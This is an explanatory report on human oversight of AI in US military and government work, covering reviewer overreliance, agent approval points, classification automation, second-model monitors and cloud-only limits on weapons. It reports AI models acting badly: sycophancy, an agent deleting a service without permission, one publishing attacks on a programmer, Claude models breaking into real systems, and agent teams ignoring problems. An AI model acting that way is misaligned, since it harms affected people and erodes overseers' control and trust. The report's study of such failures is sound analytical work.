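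Readers may never suspect that a model's answer is wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) attributes unnoticed errors partly to readers relying on plausible wording when checking would take effort. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult questions with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had generated the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity in the summer of 2024, and half of those each person saw were wrong. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

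Readers also often miss or disregard contradictions within an answer. One of Theta's answers stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent and 70% of those whose explanations contradicted themselves.

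Sources helped for similar reasons and had similar limits. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links to real web pages raised the share of participants who got the question right from 22% to 32%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When participants opened a link for a wrong answer, they got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they ignored the links. Some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click.

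Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 participants used GPT-4 to rank items for survival scenarios, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible false statements into the model's replies, and participants could use a search engine on the same screen. People who let few of the errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the model. These are correlations, so slowing down a careless user might not make them careful. They do suggest that a log of how staff handle a model's text could be better evidence of careful review than a signature at the end.

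*For the record*, a review article on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in one set of speech-recognition notes. This is among the strongest evidence for human review, though the article warns that omissions may still be especially hard to find. A doctor who has just seen the patient can also compare the note with their memory of the visit, while an analyst who has not read the reports has no such memory to use.

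### Do explanations help?

A reviewer can ask the model to explain its answer, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations mainly made people agree with the model more. Without sources, an explanation raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 67% to 78% when the model was right, but lowered it from 22% to 17% when the model was wrong. Participants were also more confident in both cases. Explanations therefore help if the model is usually right, because people follow it more often, but they don't make people better at spotting its errors.

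An experiment with specialists seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation that led to a diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, while the other two groups showed no clear improvement.

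Spitzer and colleagues' data give only limited support for their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The step-by-step explanations also came with more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the model's correctness was the same in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step version. This analysis used fewer and probably easier cases, so it could have missed a real benefit.

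The ranked list had the worst result. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They may have treated the order as a recommendation, even though the list also gave them alternatives. Military planners could treat a model's ranked list of strike options the same way.

The next table applies the rates from these experiments to 200 wrong recommendations.

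| Reviewers and type of advice | Wrong advice followed | Out of 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets, aircraft identification (Kahn and colleagues) | 8% | 17 |
| Young public, aircraft identification (Kahn and colleagues) | 18% | 36 |
| Radiologists, single diagnosis (Spitzer and colleagues) | 25–31% | 50–61 |
| Radiologists, step-by-step explanation (Spitzer and colleagues) | 30% | 61 |
| Radiologists, ranked list (Spitzer and colleagues) | 63–80% | 127–160 |
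| Public, answer with sources only (Kim and colleagues) | 68% | 136 |
| Public, answer with explanation only (Kim and colleagues) | 83% | 166 |

The first two rows count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one, while the others count everyone whose final answer matched the model's error, including those who would have been wrong anyway. The rough estimate of 63 for the cadets' total uses the second measure and is close to most of the radiologists' results. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so their rates are near the upper end of what to expect. The table is stronger evidence that the task and the form of the advice matter than that any one profession is good or bad at reviewing.

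### When the model agrees with the user

A language model's answer also depends on what the user appears to believe. If an analyst asks, "Do these reports confirm that the warehouse is a rocket store?", the question reveals the answer the analyst expects, and the model may select evidence that fits it. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses simulated consultations to study a medical version of the problem, in which a patient states a preferred diagnosis or describes the symptoms in a way that favours it.

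Sycophancy is a problem for human oversight because it makes the reviewer and the model less independent of each other. In the aircraft test, the AI's advice was random, so its agreement with a cadet could not have been sycophantic. If a model instead agrees because the analyst hinted at the answer, the analyst has no new evidence but will probably feel more certain. A commander may then believe that the analyst and the model reached the same conclusion independently.

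Questioning the model further is a poor substitute for checking its answer. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their answers when users challenged them or asked again, and Liu and colleagues list mistaken backtracking among the reasons that model output is hard to verify. Such a model may change a correct answer as readily as a wrong one. Questioning can also leave a mistake in place. Some of Liu's participants doubted a false statement and asked the model about it, but still accepted it.

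Researchers do not know how often professionals notice that a model is repeating their own opinion. None of the 18 studies listed by Blanchard and colleagues varied whether the model agreed with the user's existing view. In a simple military experiment, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same reports and tell only one group what their commander suspects.

### Evidence from everyday work

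Reviewers in laboratory experiments have little at stake, and professionals may be more careful in their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives some support for this. In that trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of real patients. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot. The researchers treat this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because the trial did not plant any.

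Professionals can also ignore a model's work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that a model had drafted to patients' messages. Staff may have had no use for most of the drafts, rather than an aversion to algorithms, because the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

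Bean and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy in an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review. Members of the public who used leading language models as medical assistants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. A person working with a capable model can therefore do worse than the model alone. A test of human oversight needs to count both the good advice that people discard or distort and the bad advice that they accept. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does this for AI-written plans and drafts by recording both missed errors and unnecessary corrections.

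### How many errors would the model make?

How well reviewers need to perform depends on the advice they receive. Drinkall's benchmark, which produced the civilian-strike figures given earlier for Llama and Gemini, measures one kind of bad military advice. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5, released in 2025. None of the versions tested was adapted for military use.

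In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations in an air conflict over 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. The kinds of strike were split equally between military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. After each turn, a separate prompt summarised what had happened and the nations responded. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

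| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically reliable amount in the number of civilian strikes, and no models differed reliably on dual-use targets. Six nations could each take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 actions per simulation. Even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of that maximum, so a reviewer would have to find three or four strikes among potentially hundreds of other decisions.

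The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A reviewer who checked a model closely at the start of a long planning session and then relaxed would be paying less attention when the expected harm was higher.

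The benchmark exaggerates some risks. Half of the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. The benchmark also had no human comparison group. Nobody reviewed the models' choices, so the results cannot show how many of the chosen strikes a person would have stopped.

The civilian strikes would probably have been the easiest to stop. The action list labelled a hospital as a hospital, and almost any officer would refuse to attack a target with that label. Dual-use targets are harder to review because each one requires a judgement about proportionality. A civilian building is hardest to review when the target file wrongly describes it as military, as anonymous accounts suggest happened with the school in Minab. To measure that risk, researchers would have to give military staff realistic target files with planted errors and omissions, and count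 how many the staff found.

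## What changes when the model acts as well as advises?

A wrong summary does no harm until somebody relies on it, which gives at least one person a chance to notice the mistake. An agent with permission to change records, send messages or install software can act before anyone has that chance, and people may learn of the mistake only from a log. Oversight of an agent therefore depends largely on where it must stop and wait for a person.

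### From a goal to an action

Suppose a security office has 600 old logistics reports marked Secret and believes that many no longer need protection. It gives the job to an agent, which works like this:

1. *Goal.* A security officer tells the agent to compare each report with the current classification guide, which lists what is secret and at what level. The agent is to copy any report that no longer needs protection to an unclassified network.
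2. *Plan.* The model writes out the steps: open a report, find the relevant entries in the guide and record a proposed marking. If the report can be released, the agent will also update the register and copy the file.
3. *Tool call.* The model produces a command, such as "open report 1". The program around the model checks that the agent has permission and executes the command.
4. *Result.* The program adds the text of the report to the prompt.
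5. *Next step.* The model calculates its next output from the goal, the plan and the results so far. It may continue with the plan or change it, for example if the guide has no entry on the subject.

The last three steps repeat until the job is finished. If the agent takes three actions on each of 600 reports and two more on each of the 150 it decides to release, it takes 2,100 actions in all. If each action independently had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the agent would have about a 12% chance of finishing without a mistake. In practice, mistakes are often connected. An agent that opened an outdated guide at the start could judge every report by it.

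### Where to put a person

An approval rule is strongest when the program enforces it by holding the command until an official releases it. Telling the model in the prompt to ask first is weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction.

Approving the plan might take the officer half an hour, and the agent can then work without interruption. The officer can catch a badly worded goal or an outdated guide, either of which could spoil the whole job. But the plan cannot show what is in the reports, and the agent may depart from it after an unexpected result unless the program blocks actions outside the plan.

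If an officer had to approve each action, the 2,100 approvals would take 35 hours at a minute each. Most requests would be to open a file or look up a paragraph, so the officer would probably be clicking "yes" out of habit by the time a risky one arrived. Reviewing actions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the US rules on classification, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. For example, ten individually harmless delivery reports might together show where a unit is going.

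If the officer approves only irreversible actions, 150 releases need a decision, because the officer can restore an old marking but cannot take back a file that people on another network have read. At ten minutes each, these decisions take 25 hours, and each release gets ten times as much attention as before. The agent can also present all the releases together at the end, so the officer can look for patterns across them. However, the officer never sees the 450 reports that the agent kept secret, some of which other people may need.

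Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts two civilian cases. Amazon's agent Kiro reportedly deleted an entire software service to upgrade it, without needing permission, and caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent published essays denouncing a programmer who had rejected its change to public code. A rule requiring approval for deletions would have stopped the first agent but not the second.

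Reading the log afterwards causes no delay, and it takes about six hours at ten seconds per entry. It can reveal repeated faults and lets the officer reverse changes to markings, but it comes too late to stop any report the agent has released. Someone who reads the log the next morning is not even on the loop, because the agent has already acted.

| Approval point | Staff time | Delay to the agent | Main protection | Main gap |
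|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 30 minutes | One wait, at the start | Wrong goal or outdated guide | Anything the plan does not show |
| Each action | 35 hours | 2,100 waits | Single mistakes that the officer recognises | Habitual approval; combined effects |
| Irreversible actions | 25 hours | 150 waits, or one if the agent saves them for the end | Wrongful release | Reports wrongly kept secret |
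| Log afterwards | 6 hours | None | Repeated faults and reversible mistakes | Releases already made |

Approving the plan, checking every release and reading the log would take the officer about 31 hours, still less than approving every action. For old reports this is probably the best arrangement, because a few days' delay does little harm. Delay matters more when an agent is patching software, since attackers can exploit a known weakness until somebody installs the patch.

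### The September 2026 software guidance

The Pentagon's rules on AI-assisted software, in force since 8 September 2026, require approval of certain changes but not of the agent's individual steps. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) tells each part of the department to set up a review based on risk. At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". That would presumably include a change to how a system checks passwords, but not a change to the colour of a button.

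All AI-generated code must also go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as code that people write. The review must check for problems including security weaknesses, logical errors and subtle bugs before the code is added to the rest of the program. The rule does not require a person to do the review, and the instruction elsewhere favours automated checks where feasible. If a team already has a colleague read every change, it would have to do the same or something similar for AI-written changes. A team that relies on automated tests for routine changes could arguably use them for routine AI-written changes too.

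Developers remain fully accountable for AI-written code, which the instruction treats as "unverified input". Designated authorities must be able to audit how teams use the AI tools, and teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test software. If a model makes a particular mistake, these records could help the department find other code with the same fault. The department must also set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

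These rules mainly cover code, but an agent that restarts a server or deletes a database acts on a running system. It is debatable whether Kiro's deletion would count as an AI-generated change to critical functionality. The question matters in practice because the Pentagon has asked companies for coding agents that can test and deploy software as well as write it. The request specifies "human oversight", according to the government technology publication MeriTalk, but that phrase could mean approving each deployment or reading about it later.

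The Pentagon's advice to software teams supports investing in these checks. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* cites research in which organisations that adopted AI code generation quickly, without matching oversight, had more duplicated code and declining quality. It also cites a 2025 industry report that linked quality to the design of oversight, not the amount of AI used. This is a correlation, and well-run teams may be better at both software and oversight.

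### What GenAI.mil agents can do

People who cannot program can also build agents. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced that Google had added a tool called Agent Designer to its part of GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some ready-made agents were also available.

By mid-April, users had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average agent had been used about 11 times. A popular agent can be used thousands of times a week, so most others were probably used only a few times. Officials' widely quoted figure of 100,000 agents predates ChatGPT's custom GPTs, because ChatGPT didn't reach the portal until August.

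The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes agents that carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and can be shared with a team. Its examples are writing after-action reports, turning images into memos and analysing financial data. Another popular use, according to the official, is drafting a staff estimate, which sets out what an operation would require. The user is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that the agent does not need a person involved at each step. It may therefore read several files and write the whole draft before anyone checks it.

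GenAI.mil's agents are authorised for unclassified work at Impact Level 5, but there seems to be no public list of the systems in which they can make changes. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* mentions connectors to data stores and tells administrators to verify each account's permissions, but this is general advice to government customers and does not reveal GenAI.mil's settings. If most of the agents only produce text, as the official's complaint to Vincent suggests, users review their output much as they would any chatbot's draft.

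Sharing an agent makes this review harder, because the person who reads the draft may not know the creator's instructions. If the creator told an agent that drafts after-action reports to concentrate on successes, every unit that uses it could receive reports that play down the same kind of failure.

The official cited the Impact Level 5 authorisation as evidence of rigorous security controls. It is good evidence of how the system protects information, but it does not show that drafts are accurate or that an agent will request approval before acting. Robert Malpass, a deputy to the Pentagon's AI chief, said he was "on team 'Go Fast'" and told a conference that a separate team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work involving AI.

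### The October 2026 classification pilot

The Pentagon also plans to use AI to manage secrets. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, on 5 October 2026. His memo calls for a small-scale deployment within six months, and if the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, which are the first decisions that information is secret. By 24 November, the department was rolling out a new system for its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

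An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At a minute per page, nearly 1,200 people would need a year to read them. According to the summary in IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force was seeking software to manage the entire classification life cycle.

A related tool, Battering Ram, converts paper classification guides into digital form. AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* reports that Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security official, wants a database that records the conditions under which each item is unclassified, secret or top secret. He said that some current guides allow the same document to be either unclassified or top secret. A clear database would remove such contradictions. An official could check a rule once before software applied it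 to thousands of documents, but any error in the rule would affect all of them.

It is unclear what human checks Feinberg's memo adds. The existing ones come from Obama's 2009 order, which still applies when agencies use AI, as the government's Information Security Oversight Office confirmed in a March notice, ISOO (2026). The order reserves several decisions for people:

- **Original classification.** Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify information in the first place. The official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.
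- **Classification guides.** An official with this authority must approve each guide "personally and in writing".
- **Derivative classification.** People who apply an earlier decision to a new document do not need this authority, but must be identifiable for each document they mark.
- **Declassification.** The official who classified the information can declassify it, as can a successor or supervisor. An official also sets a date or event in advance, after which the information normally becomes unclassified without another decision.

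Under these rules, ACME can propose an original classification but cannot make one. The order does not set a minimum time for the official's decision. An official who accepted hundreds of proposals a day without reading them would struggle to describe the damage in each case, but their signatures would look the same as a careful colleague's.

The position on derivative classification is less certain. If ACME marked new documents automatically, the department could name a person responsible for each one, but that person might never have opened the document. The oversight office's notice mainly covers protecting classified information that people put into AI systems, and sets no rule on who must review a model's classification decisions.

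Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification. He thought most information was probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much, but warned that mistakes could happen faster and go unnoticed. An adversary could also piece together something secret from many separately declassified documents. Requiring a person's approval whenever ACME lowers a marking would address the most dangerous mistakes, because officials can correct an excessive marking later but cannot undo a disclosure to an adversary. The reviewer would still need to look at related releases together.

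### Using one model to check another

Since people cannot read 140 million pages quickly, a second model could check the first one's work. The second model receives a proposed action, ideally with the documents it is based on, and either lets the action proceed or refers it to a person. It can check every action faster than any team of officials could. Suppliers use classifiers in a similar way to enforce their own usage policies.

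The benefit of having a second model check the first depends on the two making different mistakes. Suppose the first model marks 10,000 documents and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. If the second model misses a tenth of these errors at random, 20 remain. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that both models share, the second model misses all 100 of those and 10 of the other 100, leaving 110. A third model with the same blind spot would only reduce the total to 101.

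Models can share blind spots because they were trained on much of the same text, and two copies of one model have even more in common. They can also make the same mistake by using the same source. If both consult an outdated guide, they may agree that a sensitive report is safe to release, and an official could easily mistake their agreement for two independent opinions.

Giving the second model different information may therefore help more than buying it from a different company. In the warehouse case, a second model could have searched the sixty original reports for any mention of civilians. Planting known errors would show how many get past both models.

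Adding agents can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

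On a military network, one agent might find a weakness, another write the patch and a third install it. These results suggest explicitly assigning one of them to check the work, rather than assuming that each agent will do so. The experiments did not use military tasks, so the size of the effect on a military network is unknown. They also do not show that a single agent would be safe enough to work without human approval.

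### When a test reaches real systems

Recent cybersecurity tests show what can go wrong when a model acts. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

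Approving the plan would probably not have prevented this, because attacking a simulated network is a reasonable plan for such a test. The commands went to the wrong place. Blocking outside connections or requiring approval before an agent first contacted a new system would have helped more. Military cyber units that test agents on practice networks need similar barriers between those networks and their operational ones. An air gap would not protect other systems on the same classified network.

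Four incidents cannot show how often this would happen in military use. The models' task was to break into systems, which is very different from sorting logistics reports, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. It did not find that the models had tried to hide what they did, so people reading the logs could probably have worked it out, but only after the models had entered somebody else's systems.

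## Does cloud-only access keep a model out of weapons?

A network barrier can stop a model even when its instructions and its supervisors fail. OpenAI relies on such a barrier to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. Under its agreement with the Pentagon, the models run only in the cloud, which keeps them off the drones. But most decisions in a drone strike come before the last seconds of flight, and a model in a data centre can contribute to nearly all of them.

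### OpenAI's argument

In its February 2026 FAQ, OpenAI says that cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs an AI model on the weapon itself.
2. The agreement allows OpenAI's models to run only in the cloud.
3. Therefore, the models cannot power fully autonomous weapons.

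The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it is narrower than the red line on the same page, which rules out using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". A model in a data centre could direct a drone remotely, much as an air traffic controller directs aircraft from the ground. Besides cloud-only access, OpenAI cites the contract's wording, its safety stack and its cleared staff as safeguards.

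Transformer's reasoning for the first premise is that a weapon making its own decisions in battle has to carry its model, because an enemy could easily sever its connection to a data centre.

### Why a weapon might need its own model

Latency is the delay between sending a message and getting a reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between a data centre and a drone 11,000 kilometres away takes at least a tenth of a second. A round trip through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second. The model may then need another second to produce an answer. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres during the combined satellite and model delay of a second and a half. That delay is too long for dodging a wall or hitting a moving truck, but short enough for deciding which of three farms to search.

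If one drone's video takes 5 megabits per second of bandwidth, a hundred drones need 500, which is a lot for a battlefield radio network. An order to fly to certain coordinates takes only a few hundred bytes. A weak link could therefore carry a cloud model's orders to a whole swarm, but not all of the swarm's video back to the model. The drones could send occasional still pictures instead.

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that its receiver cannot pick out the signal. DroneDJ (2026) describes battlefields as saturated with electronic interference and concludes that each drone in a swarm must carry significant processing power and operate semi-independently. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) point out in *EdgeRunner 20B* that an enemy may also destroy the data centre or the network that leads to it. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models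 for use on local devices, but the point is hard to dispute.

The first premise is therefore true of a weapon that must finish its attack after losing its link, but not of every fully autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of where the computer is. If a model in Virginia chose targets and sent the coordinates straight to a drone, no person would be choosing the targets, so the weapon would be autonomous for as long as the link worked. A jammer might stop it by cutting the link.

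A military could reasonably accept that risk, because some enemies have few jammers and some targets are far from any. Engineers can also program a drone to switch to a small onboard model or fly home when the link fails.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic considered a similar arrangement before OpenAI signed its agreement, according to a source familiar with the talks quoted in The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. Under this proposal, the Pentagon would promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Claude might summarise intelligence before an operation, but it would not make the decision to kill.

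Anthropic was not satisfied, arguing that in modern military systems the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can form a mesh network, in which each one relays messages for its neighbours, so a single drone with a good connection can link the others to a data centre. The drones' designers expect them to survive without a connection, but the military will want to keep them connected for as long as possible because the most powerful models are in the cloud.

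Hvylya, which quotes more of the same article, adds that the Pentagon's cloud programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, partly aims to move computing closer to combat. The Atlantic's source said that if a model makes battlefield decisions, keeping it on a server in Virginia is ethically "a distinction without much difference".

A model could run in a data centre in Virginia, in a server room at a regional headquarters, in a rack on a ship or in a truck near the front, or on the drone itself. OpenAI's published text does not define where the cloud ends. If the rack in the truck counts as cloud, the link to the drone may be only a few kilometres long, which cuts the delay and makes jamming harder. The closer the cloud is to the fighting, the less reason there is to put the model on the weapon, which weakens OpenAI's first premise.

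This account of the talks comes from one anonymous source who appears sympathetic to Anthropic. The technical argument does not depend on that source, but it shows only what is possible. There is no public evidence that any US drone takes its targets directly from a language model in the cloud.

### A drone strike in six stages

In another hypothetical case, an enemy unit moves a truck-mounted rocket launcher between several farms. A headquarters wants to destroy the launcher with a drone carrying a small explosive charge.

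1. *Intelligence summary.* A cloud model condenses a week of reports and lists the farms where the launcher has appeared.
2. *Target nomination.* The model compares the reports with new images and proposes a barn at the third farm as the most likely hiding place.
3. *Weapon and route planning.* The model suggests a drone with enough range and writes a route around known air defences. A technician loads the route onto the drone.
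4. *Approval.* An officer reads a one-page brief, drafted by the model, and approves an attack on the launcher in the barn.
5. *Flight and final guidance.* For twenty minutes the drone sends back a picture every few seconds. One picture shows the launcher leaving the barn, and the cloud model sends the drone new coordinates. Then a jammer cuts the link. A small image-recognition model on the drone finds the launcher and steers into it.
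6. *Damage assessment.* A second drone photographs the site. The cloud model reports that the launcher may still work and recommends another strike, which takes the staff back to the second stage.

| Stage | Can a cloud model take part? | Does this need a link to the attacking drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence summary | Yes | No |
| Target nomination | Yes | No |
| Weapon and route planning | Yes | No, if staff load the route before take-off |
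| Approval | Yes, by drafting the brief; the cloud-only term would not stop it from approving the attack as well | No |
| Flight with a link | Yes, by sending new instructions | Yes |
| Final guidance without a link | No | No link exists |
| Damage assessment | Yes | No, if another drone supplies the pictures |

Cloud-only access reliably keeps a model out of just one part of a strike, the onboard guidance after the link has failed. The model can be used in every other part unless another rule or safeguard prevents it. Transformer quotes a similar conclusion from The Verge, whose source knew about the AI companies' negotiations with the Pentagon: powerful algorithms in the cloud make most of the earlier decisions, even when a local machine makes the final one.

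The change of coordinates in the fifth stage is probably the greatest problem for oversight. The officer approved an attack on a launcher in a barn, perhaps after checking that nobody lived nearby, but the drone then followed the launcher to a place that no person had checked. The cloud-only term does not require fresh approval when the location changes. A rule requiring it would help, and the link that carried the coordinates could also have carried a request to the officer.

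A large language model would also be a poor choice for the excluded part. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to decide whether an object is a target, while the rest of the processing happens in the cloud. The Bumblebee drone can complete an attack by itself after a person selects the target. Keeping ChatGPT in a data centre would make little difference to either design.

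The cloud-only term still has some value. A swarm with a powerful language model on board could keep making new plans for hours without any link, which a small vision model cannot do. As chips improve and more capable models fit on a drone, a supplier's refusal to install them there will rule out more uses.

### How a model's work can reach the device

A cloud model produced the route in the third stage, and the drone followed it without a link. A coding agent could go much further and write the software that recognises launchers and steers the drone towards them. Once a technician had loaded the program, the drone would need neither the data centre nor OpenAI, even though the model had never left the cloud. OpenAI's contract bars the use of its system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons in some cases, but writing a weapon's software probably doesn't count as directing it.

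Code has one advantage over a live model for oversight. Testers can run the same program thousands of times before anyone uses it, though only in situations they think of, and the program will not change during the flight.

The military can also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The user needs no connection to the developer, who cannot see the prompts or take the model back. OpenAI has released such models, including gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion weights. Stored at four bits each, the weights would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold in memory.

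FitzGerald and colleagues adapted gpt-oss-20b for military use. One language model summarised military documents, another wrote questions and answers from them, and a third approved, corrected or discarded the results. This left 1.6 million records for training. The team tested the new model, EdgeRunner 20B, on four sets of military questions against OpenAI's GPT-5, at the time one of the strongest cloud models. Each model took each test at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. EdgeRunner did reliably better in three of the 12 comparisons and reliably worse in two. The other seven showed no reliable difference.

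FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity, which is somewhat generous. Three of the four tests had fewer than 450 questions, so fairly large gaps could be due to chance. On the combat medicine test, EdgeRunner made 32% more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, yet the result counts as a tie. The company also wrote the tests, keeps them secret and used another language model to mark the answers. The questions tested military knowledge, so they do not show that EdgeRunner could fly a drone or recognise a target. Even so, the results are good evidence that a laptop model can answer many routine military questions about as well as a leading cloud model of the same year.

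The US military wanted models it could run on local computers well before the dispute over the cloud. In May 2025, officials from OpenAI, the data company Scale AI and US European Command described efforts to bring the power of cloud models to local computers, according to Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025). That November, CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice about a WIRED article, reported that the military and defence contractors had shown significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, called gpt-oss. There is no public evidence that anyone has put gpt-oss into a weapon. But OpenAI's agreement to keep its best models in the cloud would not prevent this, because the agreement does not cover models that anyone can download.

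A developer can also use a method called distillation, which involves sending a large model many prompts, recording the replies and training a small model to give similar ones. On a narrow subject, the small model may learn much of what the large one can do and still fit on a device. Distillation doesn't always work. When FitzGerald's team added reasoning text from the larger gpt-oss-120b to the training data, the results got worse every time.

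Suppliers may find distillation hard to stop. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3, according to a WIRED podcast. If the accusation is correct, a foreign company distilled the models against Anthropic's wishes. Distillation would be easier for the Pentagon, which can presumably keep the replies it receives on its own networks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon train other models on those replies.

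### The drone-swarm contest

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a contest for software to command groups of drones. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that the contest offered up to $100 million for a way to direct swarms on land, at sea or in the air. The software, called the Orchestrator, had to accept spoken or written commands and coordinate the fleet in real time, according to NextGen Defense.

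A language model is useful here because it lets a commander give orders in everyday language. If the commander says, "Search the valley and report any launchers", the model can turn the order into a search area for each drone, an object to look for and an instruction to send pictures. Ordinary software then flies the drones and keeps them from colliding.

OpenAI backed a bid led by the software company Applied Intuition, DroneDJ reports, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI's part was "mission control", which meant turning voice and other instructions into digital commands. The Decoder, also citing Bloomberg, adds that OpenAI's technology would not operate the drone swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. Several defence officials were worried about generative AI in weapons platforms and wanted to limit it to translating commands, without letting it control how the drones behaved.

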